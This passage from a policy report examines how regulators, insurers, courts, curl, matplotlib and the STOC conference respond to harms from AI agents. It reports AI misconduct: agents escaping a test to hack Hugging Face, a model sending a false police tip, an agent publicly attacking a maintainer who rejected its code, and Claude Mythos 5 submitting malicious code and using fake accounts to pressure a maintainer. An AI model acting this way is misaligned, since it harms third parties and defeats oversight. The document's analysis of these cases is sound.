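The FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. That power is better suited to companies that mislead customers about their safeguards than to the July attack, where the main victim was another company and nobody had sold it anything. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, though it can impose long-lasting orders and seek fines from companies that break them.

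California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Most of the law's definitions of such an incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack might qualify because OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking but not escape, although lawyers could dispute almost every part of that definition.

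New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. From 2028, the Illinois law will also require large developers to pay for annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it. The reported silence about the German website lasted weeks, but a hacked website with no serious harm may not count as a critical incident. Broadening the definition of a critical incident would probably get more cases reported than shortening the deadline.

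The federal government's quickest tool has been export control, meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Klonick recounts that in June 2026 the administration used it to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. OpenAI also agreed to a government request to delay GPT-5.6 Sol, which later took part in the Hugging Face attack. Even so, the model was on sale by the end of July. Alan Rozenshtein, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, had already argued that export control was working as a kill switch and raised serious due process problems.

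Holding back the release of an AI agent protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it doesn't reduce the risk from tests inside the company, and a longer wait could mean more of those tests.

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The force warned that it would not tolerate delay, but the warning did not have the force of a statute. President Trump had described the safety commitments that AI executives signed in September as "morally binding".

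### The July attacks and the four tests

OpenAI partly passes the first test because it admitted that the agents were its own. Hugging Face had investigated for days without finding out whose they were. It is still unclear whether the law would require OpenAI to pay, and a less open company might have said nothing.

On the second test, OpenAI clearly had the means to prevent the attack, and its reasons to do so were mostly commercial. It had to delay research and risked losing the trust of business customers, but it had little to fear from hacking law. A smaller developer with less reputation to protect would have had fewer reasons to be careful.

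Companies and governments differed widely on the third test. OpenAI changed its testing rules within weeks. American legislators drafted bills almost at once, but more than four months after the attack Congress had enacted none of the proposals discussed here. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including those anyone can download, to reach comparable hacking ability soon, so rules written for a few large developers could be out of date before they take effect.

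As for the fourth, the FTC and the export-control authorities are stretching powers that Congress gave them for other purposes, which is what Ramzanali and Lenhart mean by regulatory debt. The FTC can still investigate companies properly with stretched powers. Export control is more worrying, because officials can use it to keep a product from the American public without explaining in open court why the product is dangerous.

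## Insurers deciding whether to cover AI agents

OpenAI could afford to pay for what its agents did in July 2026, but a small company whose agent caused a large loss probably could not. An insurer can cover such a loss because it collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who face claims.

Insurers can also make customers more careful by rewarding precautions, but customers may take less care once the insurer will pay for their losses, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard.

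Insurers seem to have helped make American anaesthesia safer. As premiums rose, malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled claims records to find out what was going wrong. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted safer practices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so insurers deserve only part of the credit.

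### Why a small deployer takes too little care

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a firm spends x a year on care, which leaves a probability p(x) that it will cause harm h. If it must pay for all the harm, it chooses x to minimise:

x + p(x)h

A judgment-proof firm, whose assets y are smaller than h, instead minimises:

x + p(x)y

Suppose a security firm with $400,000 in assets uses an AI agent to look for flaws in customers' networks. If the agent got into a third party's computers by mistake, it could do $10 million of damage, for which the firm would be strictly liable. If the firm spends x dollars on precautions, the chance of this happening in a year is p(x) = 0.1 / (1 + x/10,000). That chance is 10% with no precautions, 5% if the firm spends $10,000, and 1% if it spends $90,000.

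The firm keeps spending on care until another dollar reduces its expected losses by only a dollar. It would spend $90,000 if it had to pay the full $10 million, but it stops at $10,000 because it has only $400,000 to lose. Strangers then bear an uncompensated expected loss of $480,000 a year (5% of $9.6 million).

Now suppose the law requires the firm to buy insurance, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the claims it expects.

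| Situation | Firm's yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10,000 | 5% |
| Compulsory $1 million policy, insurer can observe care | $27,000 | 2.7% |
| Compulsory $10 million policy, insurer can observe care | $90,000 | 1% |
| Compulsory $10 million policy, insurer cannot observe care | Nothing | 10% |

If the firm is fully insured and the insurer can check the firm's precautions, the firm takes as much care as a rich one would, because each improvement lowers its premium. It pays $100,000 for the policy and $90,000 for care, so it will use the agent only if the benefit is more than $190,000 a year. Without insurance, it would use the agent for a benefit of just over $30,000.

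If the insurer cannot observe how much care the firm takes, precautions no longer lower the premium and the firm stops taking them. The insurer must then charge $1 million, which the firm cannot pay, so the insurance requirement becomes a ban. A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, does not solve this because the firm cannot pay one above $400,000 and so will never take more care than it did without insurance. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) models the same problem for medical AI, where each increase in cover leaves the company with less to lose from errors. Shavell concluded in 2005 that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

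Surveys suggest that insurers do not yet have good information about how their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite one in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately. In another survey, however, only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

### Exclusions from general liability policies

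Most businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. Older policies did not mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for AI accidents it had never priced. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives descriptions of the exclusions from Verisk, ISO's parent company. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

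| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A visitor follows a chatbot's faulty directions and gets hurt |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, which includes libel | A sales agent falsely accuses a rival of fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | A heater with AI-written controls starts a fire |

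ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content, including text and code. This definition covers today's AI agents, which run on language models. The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and in *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how broadly this phrase applies. If an engineer used a chatbot to draft one page of a design that later failed, an insurer could argue that the exclusion applied.

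By April, large insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use these forms or their own versions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. The number of customers affected is unknown, because an insurer may file a form without adding it to many policies. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) indicates that most insurers' policies still did not address AI in September.

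These exclusions would also make little difference to the security firm, because general liability policies usually do not pay for purely financial losses or damaged data. Companies use cyber and professional liability policies to cover those.

### Cyber policies and agents that have permission

Cyber insurers have mostly tried to maintain their coverage. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing or rewording policies, and that insurers are generally clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE says its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents caused by AI.

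Cases without an intruder are harder. Most cyber policies pay after a security event, such as a break-in or data theft by an employee. If a company gives an agent access to its network to repair flaws, and the agent exposes customer records, the company has a loss but may not have had unauthorised access. Some insurers may not consider a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed to be a cyber event. A professional liability policy might cover the loss, but the company could end up disputing the claim with two insurers.

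Cyber insurers' usual safety requirements are also a poor fit for AI agents. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, examined 357 AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. A second login step, for example, can confirm who is using an account but does not check whether an authorised agent is making a sensible payment. The incidents came from public databases and covered many kinds of AI, so the exact share may not hold for business agents.

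### Policies written for AI

Specialist insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, cover risks that other policies exclude, such as false output, poor performance and copyright infringement. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized American businesses whose AI agents act for them (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October for a service that would monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and bear the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026).

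The highest limits on such policies are about $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much, and they call the policies expensive and often narrow. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no replacement for the excluded cover from state-licensed insurers.

No reliable figures exist for how many companies buy AI insurance or what they pay for it. American regulators collect these figures for cyber insurance, and Trout and colleagues want them to do the same for AI. In one survey, more than 90% of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though people often don't buy what they say they will.

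Some insurers test an agent before covering it, much as Hartford's inspectors examined boilers. They can also set rules for how a customer builds the agent. One such rule, the "rule of two", lets an agent do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send messages or make important changes. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can steal data only if the agent can do all three. A shopping agent that reads unfamiliar websites, holds card details and places orders breaks this rule, so an insurer might require a person to approve each payment.

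### Pricing without a loss history

Insurers have few claims involving AI agents on which to base prices, and the agents change quickly. The length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims may involve much weaker agents.

Trout and colleagues propose using tests to fill the gap. Ordinary trials estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks on it show how bad a failure could be. Their formula starts with the expected loss, then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once:

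premium = (loss per failure × probability of failure × amount of use × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 refunds a year and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, and each error costs its owner $500. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. If the insurer multiplies this by adjustments of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3 and keeps 10% of the premium as its margin, the premium is $13,000. The adjustments more than double the price, and they depend largely on judgement.

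The tests must also match how the customer will use the agent. An insurer that had tested OpenAI's models only with ChatGPT's controls in place would have badly misjudged the risk of the July experiment.

Nuclear power suggests that insurers can sometimes estimate the risks of a new technology with very little accident data. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. A later study found the insurers' estimate to be roughly right. AI agents may be harder to assess, because a developer may replace a model within months, whereas insurers could study a reactor that would run for decades.

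Trout and colleagues also estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. They warn that the data are noisy and combine very different events, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more serious. Their optimism about insurance deserves some caution because the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops a safety standard for agents and would benefit if insurers relied on it.

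### One model, many claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that it will have to pay more than $20 million in a given year is below 1 in 500.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and suffer losses only when that model fails. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It must hold far more money in reserve, and customers must pay for that. Real customers' losses fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments.

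Many software companies keep a second provider's model ready in case the first stops working. This backup doesn't help when the first model keeps working but makes the same mistake for everyone.

Insurers limit this danger by capping what they will pay and excluding failures that begin with the model's provider. Such exclusions leave small deployers without cover for the faults they can do least about. The exclusions are also hard to apply, because a wrong answer may come from the model, the deployer's instructions or a document the agent read, and without good logs the parties may never find out which.

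A policy's wording can also determine whether 1,000 mistaken payments caused by one faulty update count as a single event, and therefore whether the insurer owes its limit once or many times. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, in which two aircraft hit two towers, insurers and property owners fought over the same question, with billions of dollars at stake.

### What happened when insurers withdrew

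Insurers faced a similar problem with hacking when policies written for fires and accidents turned out to cover some computer attacks. They called this "silent cyber". After the NotPetya attack of 2017 damaged thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, its property insurers argued that the damage fell under an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. By then, insurers had added cyber exclusions to many ordinary policies and were selling separate cyber cover.

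The cyber insurance market survived but remains small. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance pays for only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. Even businesses with cyber insurance recover on average 28% of what a breach costs them. If AI insurance develops the same way, most victims and deployers will bear their own losses.

Terrorism cover disappeared much faster. After 11 September 2001 insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Developers could not meet the insurance conditions on their bank loans, so major building projects stopped, and airlines had trouble flying without cover. Fear probably did more economic damage than the loss of insurance, but the lack of cover made recovery harder. In 2002 Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to sharing very large losses. The government charged insurers nothing in advance for this guarantee,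 and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the subsidy created moral hazard.

Private companies refused to invest in nuclear power until they had protection against a catastrophic claim. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Critics have long called the limit on the industry's liability a subsidy, but sharing this liability gives each company a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body and a mutual insurer, which its customers own, and safer plants pay lower premiums.

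### Should the law require insurance?

Trout would require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's. A developer could not meet the requirement by buying insurance from a company it owned, because it would still bear the risk. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that even large developers could not pay for such losses in full, and that the developers who most underestimate the danger may move fastest and win the market.

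Sharing losses would be harder for AI developers than for the nuclear industry. More than 90 American reactors share the $13 billion layer, at roughly $140 million each. If five AI developers shared the same sum, each would owe $2.6 billion. They might be able to pay, but one model's failure could also reduce demand for all five companies' products when they most needed money.

For smaller deployers, the case for compulsory cover is strongest when an agent can hurt strangers. A customer can ask for proof of insurance before hiring the security firm, but someone whose computer the firm's agent enters by mistake has no such chance. A low minimum level of cover would do little to help that person, as in the *Walkovszky* taxi case and the second row of the table above. Trout opposes a broad requirement with small limits, partly because companies already have commercial reasons to avoid routine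 accidents that drive customers away.

Critics doubt that insurers make good regulators. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have described insurers that underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Insurance can also attract criminals, because a hacker may demand a bigger ransom from a company whose insurer will pay. *Acting with AI* (2026) objects that insurance settles who pays but not who was responsible, and risks moral hazard unless the law ties liability to specific safeguards.

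These objections are strongest where the insurer cannot see what its customer does, and the security firm's example supports this. A legislature that makes insurance compulsory should therefore also require logs and independent tests. Supporters of insurance for AI legal advice, which *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) proposes, could reply that even imperfect insurance pays victims who would otherwise get nothing. That is a good reason to require cover, though it is weaker support for expecting fewer accidents.

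Private insurers will not cover the worst cases. Trout and colleagues put the limit of private cover at about $50 billion and think only governments could pay for larger losses. A government would probably help after a disaster that large even if it had not promised to. If it agreed beforehand, it could charge developers a premium and set safety conditions, which the terrorism programme did not do well. But it might charge too little, which would encourage the activity it was trying to make safer.

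### Insurers and the four tests

Insurance helps with the first test only if the law makes someone liable. A liability policy pays what its customer owes, so it would not help Hugging Face if a court decided that OpenAI owed nothing. Where liability is clear, a policy that explicitly covers AI lets the victim of a small deployer be paid even if the deployer lacks the money. If the policy excludes AI, the victim can collect only what the deployer itself can pay.

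Insurers can meet the second test by inspecting agents and charging less for safer ones. An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage has no money at stake, so it has no reason to inspect agents.

Insurers changed their policy wording faster than most legislatures changed the law, but the new wording mainly protects insurers. Safety standards are more useful than new wording. The standard from Trout's employer requires new tests every quarter, whereas ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, probably changes about every five years.

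An insurer's job is to carry risks that its customers cannot. Cyber insurers are still trying to do that for AI risks. General liability insurers have given themselves a way to stop covering them, and nobody has published a count of how many customers have already lost that cover.

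## Courts, software projects and conferences facing AI-made submissions

A court has to deal with every lawsuit that meets the formal requirements, whereas an insurer can turn away a customer whose risks it does not understand. Volunteer software projects and academic conferences invite work from strangers. The effort of writing a lawsuit, a bug report or a mathematical proof used to limit the number of submissions and suggest that the writer was serious. AI has removed most of that effort, but people still have to do much of the checking.

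Suppose a software project pays $500 for each genuine security flaw that outsiders report. On average, a reporter gains by sending a report if $500 times its chance of being right is more than it cost to write. A report that takes a day's work worth $200 therefore needs more than a 40% chance of being right, while one that an AI agent writes for $1 needs just over 0.2%.

Suppose the project used to receive 15 reports a week, three of them genuine, and its volunteers can check 20. Submissions then double to 30 a week, and all the extra reports are worthless. The backlog grows by 10 a week. After six months, 260 reports are waiting, and the volunteers need 13 weeks to reach a new one, even if it describes a dangerous flaw. They could check a random 20 each week and discard the rest, but they would miss a third of the genuine flaws. Picking the best-written reports would not help much, because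 AI writes the worthless ones well too.

### Fabricated citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, calls it the first federal case to address the problem and says it was supposed to deter other lawyers.

The best count since then comes from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. The database held 712 cases worldwide in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,203 by October 2026, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Of the 2,203 cases, 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 were from earlier years. Because 939 is more than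 the earlier total of 712, part of the growth comes from older cases that Charlotin added later.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American decisions involving lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 460, more than twice as many as 2025.

Sanctions have clearly not brought the number down. It is harder to say whether they have slowed its growth, because more lawyers now use AI and judges have learned to look for invented cases. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* points out that the federal judiciary keeps no central record of the sanctions it imposes. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* quotes a judge who had already concluded by February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been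 insufficient to deter the conduct".

The usual penalty may be too small to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours that a lawyer could bill at $300 each. A $3,000 penalty, the median in Vaquill's figures, makes checking worthwhile only if the lawyer thinks the chance of having to pay it is above 30%. Only 158 of the 587 decisions involving American lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and all 587 are cases where a judge noticed the problem. Lawyers also risk their reputations and licences, so the deterrent is stronger than this calculation suggests.

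Some judges have imposed much harsher penalties. The largest amount in Vaquill's count is $110,204. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and said it might have been more lenient if they had promptly admitted using AI. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that permanently dismissed the clients' claims, on top of a $15,500 sanction and more than $90,000 in legal fees. The dismissal punished the clients for something they may have known nothing about.

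Courts are also giving opposing lawyers a reason to check each other's citations. In a California appeal, the judges fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fakes. The ABA Journal reports that judges have since used stronger language about lawyers who miss an opponent's fake cases. It makes sense to put this burden on opposing lawyers, since they have to read the brief anyway and gain if they find a mistake.

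### People who sue without a lawyer

About 59% of the American decisions in the database involve people who represented themselves. These people have no law licence to lose. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases.

The share of federal civil lawsuits brought by people without lawyers has grown quickly. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of them before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. Their share was almost flat before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year. The total number of lawsuits grew by only 2.9%, so the mix of cases before judges has changed more than the number. The timing fits the spread of AI but does not prove that AI was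 the cause.

Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI drafting in 12,842 complaints. Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, about 14% showed such signs beyond what the earlier rate would predict. These complaints cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Judges can no longer rely on extensive citations as a sign that somebody put work into the case.

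The old barrier was never a good filter, though, because it kept out people with sound claims who could not afford a lawyer or write a complaint themselves. Many of the AI-drafted complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, so AI is probably helping some of the people it kept out get into court, but the study found no sign that it helps them win.

### How curl lost and regained its bug reports

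Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From 2019 it ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, credits the bounty with 87 confirmed flaws, for which it paid more than $100,000. The share of reports that were right fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025, as people used AI models to produce long, confident descriptions of flaws that did not exist.

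The curl project first asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports altogether.

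The number of reports fell sharply, and Stenberg thinks money was a large part of the problem. But Ruby, Node and Rails, three other projects that paid for reports, had seen no comparable rise.

From March 2026, curl received more reports than ever, and most were now careful and detailed. Stenberg wrote in an April post, republished by API Evangelist (2026), that junk was no longer a problem. Asked why, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). Reports soon arrived at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day.

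Good reports took more work than bad ones. For each real flaw, the team had to write a fix, find out when the mistake had entered the code and draft a public warning. Stenberg was already working more than 50 hours a week, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. Even useful reports could include many findings that were not urgent. When the team worked through 45 findings from an AI scanner, Stenberg counted five security flaws, 36 ordinary bugs, three that were not bugs and one that was completely wrong.

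Curl refused all security reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, conceded that attackers would probably not stop for the month. The number of reports stayed fairly low after the project began accepting them again, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*. But in October Stenberg announced fixes for 22 security flaws in one release, which the team had moved to an earlier date because one flaw was significant. Since 26 October, people who find less serious flaws have had to report them in public, where anyone can help fix them, while Stenberg still accepts reports of serious flaws in private.

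### Agents that put pressure on maintainers

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers (volunteers who look after the project), rejected the change because, according to PC Gamer, the task was open only to human contributors. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded that the agent was running on software called OpenClaw.

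Nobody knew at first who was responsible for the agent. Its operator later came forward, according to the headlines of Shambaugh's posts in the AI Incident Database. The attack took the operator almost no effort, whereas a person attacking a stranger over a rejected code change without an agent would have had to spend an evening on it, and most would have given up.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and some safeguards were off, so the test does not show how often it would do this in ordinary use.

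An earlier case of this tactic came to light in 2024, when a developer discovered malicious code hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool. Someone had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, while several accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow and needed help. Few people have that much patience, but an agent can run many accounts at once, so maintainers can no longer assume that each complaint comes from a different person.

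### STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee explains that it introduced experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may submit at most five papers. The conference lists all submissions publicly under their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

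In November 2026 the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice the 800 or so that recent editions drew. If each paper needs three reviews, the committee has to find about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. The rules may have discouraged some people, but they did not prevent this increase. A cap of five restrains only the most prolific authors and would not stop 800 new people from sending one paper each. Some of the extra papers are probably good, since AI systems can now prove important new theorems.

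The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory professors wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones. They also want committees to test how well the candidate understands these works. A fourth recent paper would then not help a candidate get hired. This is better than the cap because it removes a reason to write weak papers, but it works only if most committees follow it.

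### Which responses work

Holding people personally responsible works best when they have something to lose that they cannot easily replace. It therefore works better on lawyers, who cannot quickly replace a suspended licence, than on bug reporters, who can open a new account after a ban. Even for lawyers, penalties have to be larger or more certain than they have been. The State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations. These rules would mainly remove excuses, because lawyers already had to answer for what they signed.

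**Proof of identity** does little on its own. Courts know the names of people who sue without lawyers, and some of them still cite invented cases. But bans and caps depend on proof of identity, because without it one person can pose as many. The agent IDs proposed earlier would help a project such as matplotlib find an agent's operator, provided the project could refuse agents that have no ID.

Caps on submissions per person suit a conference better than a court. A judge can restrict someone who keeps filing hopeless lawsuits, but many of the AI-drafted complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample came from people who appeared to be filing for the first time, and a cap would not affect them.

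**Fees** would discourage careless reports, but Stenberg rejected them because international payments and refunds would create more work and put off some people with real findings. A refundable deposit would be fairer. In the earlier $500 example, a $20 deposit that the project keeps when a report is wrong would raise the chance of being right that a reporter needs to break even from 0.2% to about 4%. A reporter who is right half the time would lose only $10 in deposits per report on average. The project would still have to handle the payments, and a deposit would not have reduced the good reports that overwhelmed curl.

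**AI-assisted screening** is the only one of these responses that reduces the work of checking. A simple database search can find citations to nonexistent cases, but it cannot catch a real case that does not support the lawyer's point, which is the problem in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database.

Demir tested whether inexpensive AI models could help with those, using 5,314 passages from court opinions. Each passage came with a list of possible holdings, the legal rules for which the court might have cited a case. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these passages. The most cautious of four models built to give probabilities did so in 30%, but it also rejected 26% of the passages that did have a right answer. When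 Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a second model agreed, its wrong citations fell by half.

Those error rates are too high for a program to reject filings on its own, but a clerk could use its results to decide which citations to read first. Demir used cheap models on low reasoning settings, and stronger ones would probably do better.

### Does AI destroy institutions?

*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", including courts, universities and the press. It argues that even when people use AI as its designers intended, it destroys these institutions in three ways.

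- It erodes expertise. When AI is right, people stop practising their skills and passing them on to colleagues. When it is wrong, somebody else has to repair the damage.
- It short-circuits decisions. Choices that people used to debate disappear into software, and an AI system has nothing to lose and so no reason to challenge a bad order.
- It isolates people. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI-made work that creates more work for others. Of those who received it, 42% thought the colleague who sent it less trustworthy.

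The cases here support some of this. Lawyers who file briefs without reading the cases they cite are neglecting a basic skill, and Charlotin's database also includes some orders by judges. Matplotlib had labelled the rejected task "good first issue", which projects use for jobs that help newcomers learn. When an agent does such a job, it saves a little time, but a newcomer loses a chance to learn. Curl's maintainers also grew more suspicious of strangers and promised to publicly ridicule anyone who sent them AI-made junk.

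Other parts of Hartzog and Silbey's argument fit badly. They argue that AI can only draw on the past and makes institutions rigid. But AI tools found flaws in curl that decades of expert review had missed, and Stenberg's team changed its reporting rules repeatedly within a year. STOC rewrote its procedures too. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) give a general reason for doubt in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. They argue that a technology's design does not determine its social effects, because people resist, adapt and repurpose it.

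Hartzog and Silbey could reply that people under pressure will take shortcuts regardless of the rules, and three years of court sanctions give that reply some support. These cases only partly test their argument, because most of the trouble came from outsiders using AI and people still made the final decisions. Automated decisions by the state test it more directly.

### Törnberg's rules for agents

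*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, by University of Amsterdam researcher Törnberg (2026), starts from the same problem as the STOC committee but proposes new institutions built for agents. It sets out seven principles and applies them to scientific publishing.

| Principle | What it would mean for a journal |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit also contribute | Submitting a paper costs credits, which operators earn by reviewing |
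| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate jobs stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, and others decide how much attention it deserves |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, use different AI models |
| Criticism leads to correction | The journal rewards replication and revises its record when a finding fails |
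| People set the direction | Humans choose the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| The institution learns | Researchers compare different rules and change those that work badly |

The first principle addresses the queue. If every paper needs three reviews and every submitter has to supply three, the number of reviews grows as fast as the number of papers. Törnberg admits that agents might write superficial reviews or trade favours, and would therefore have others review the reviews. The fourth principle guards against the risk that ten copies of one model all miss the same error.

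Researchers could test such rules by giving different rules to identical groups of agents and comparing the results, which nobody can do with human societies. So far this is mostly a plan. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal that uses five of the principles, but reports no results from it. The scheme holds human or corporate operators responsible for their agents, so it would be hard to apply to an agent whose operator stays hidden.

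### AI-made submissions and the four tests

Courts pass the first test because somebody signs every filing. Open-source projects often fail it because a fake account doesn't identify the person behind it. Shambaugh, for example, could not tell who ran the agent that attacked him.

On the second test, lawyers can check their citations in a few hours but have often had too little reason to. People without lawyers have a strong reason to get the law right but are much less able to. Bug reporters risk almost nothing, so removing the reward was the main way curl's maintainers could influence them.

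Curl does well on the third test because its small team can change the rules in a day. But the problem changed just as quickly, from too many bad reports to too many good ones. Courts have been slower. California and Texas were still proposing verification rules in 2026, three years after *Mata*, and the number of cases had grown every year.

On the fourth, judges still read what people file, though they spend more of their time checking whether the cases it cites exist. Curl stopped doing part of its job for a month, during which anyone who found a dangerous flaw had nowhere to report it unless they had a support contract. STOC's reviewers still judge papers, but authors are also asked to show in videos that they understand their proofs, which a finished proof used to be good evidence of.

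## Government agencies that automate their own decisions

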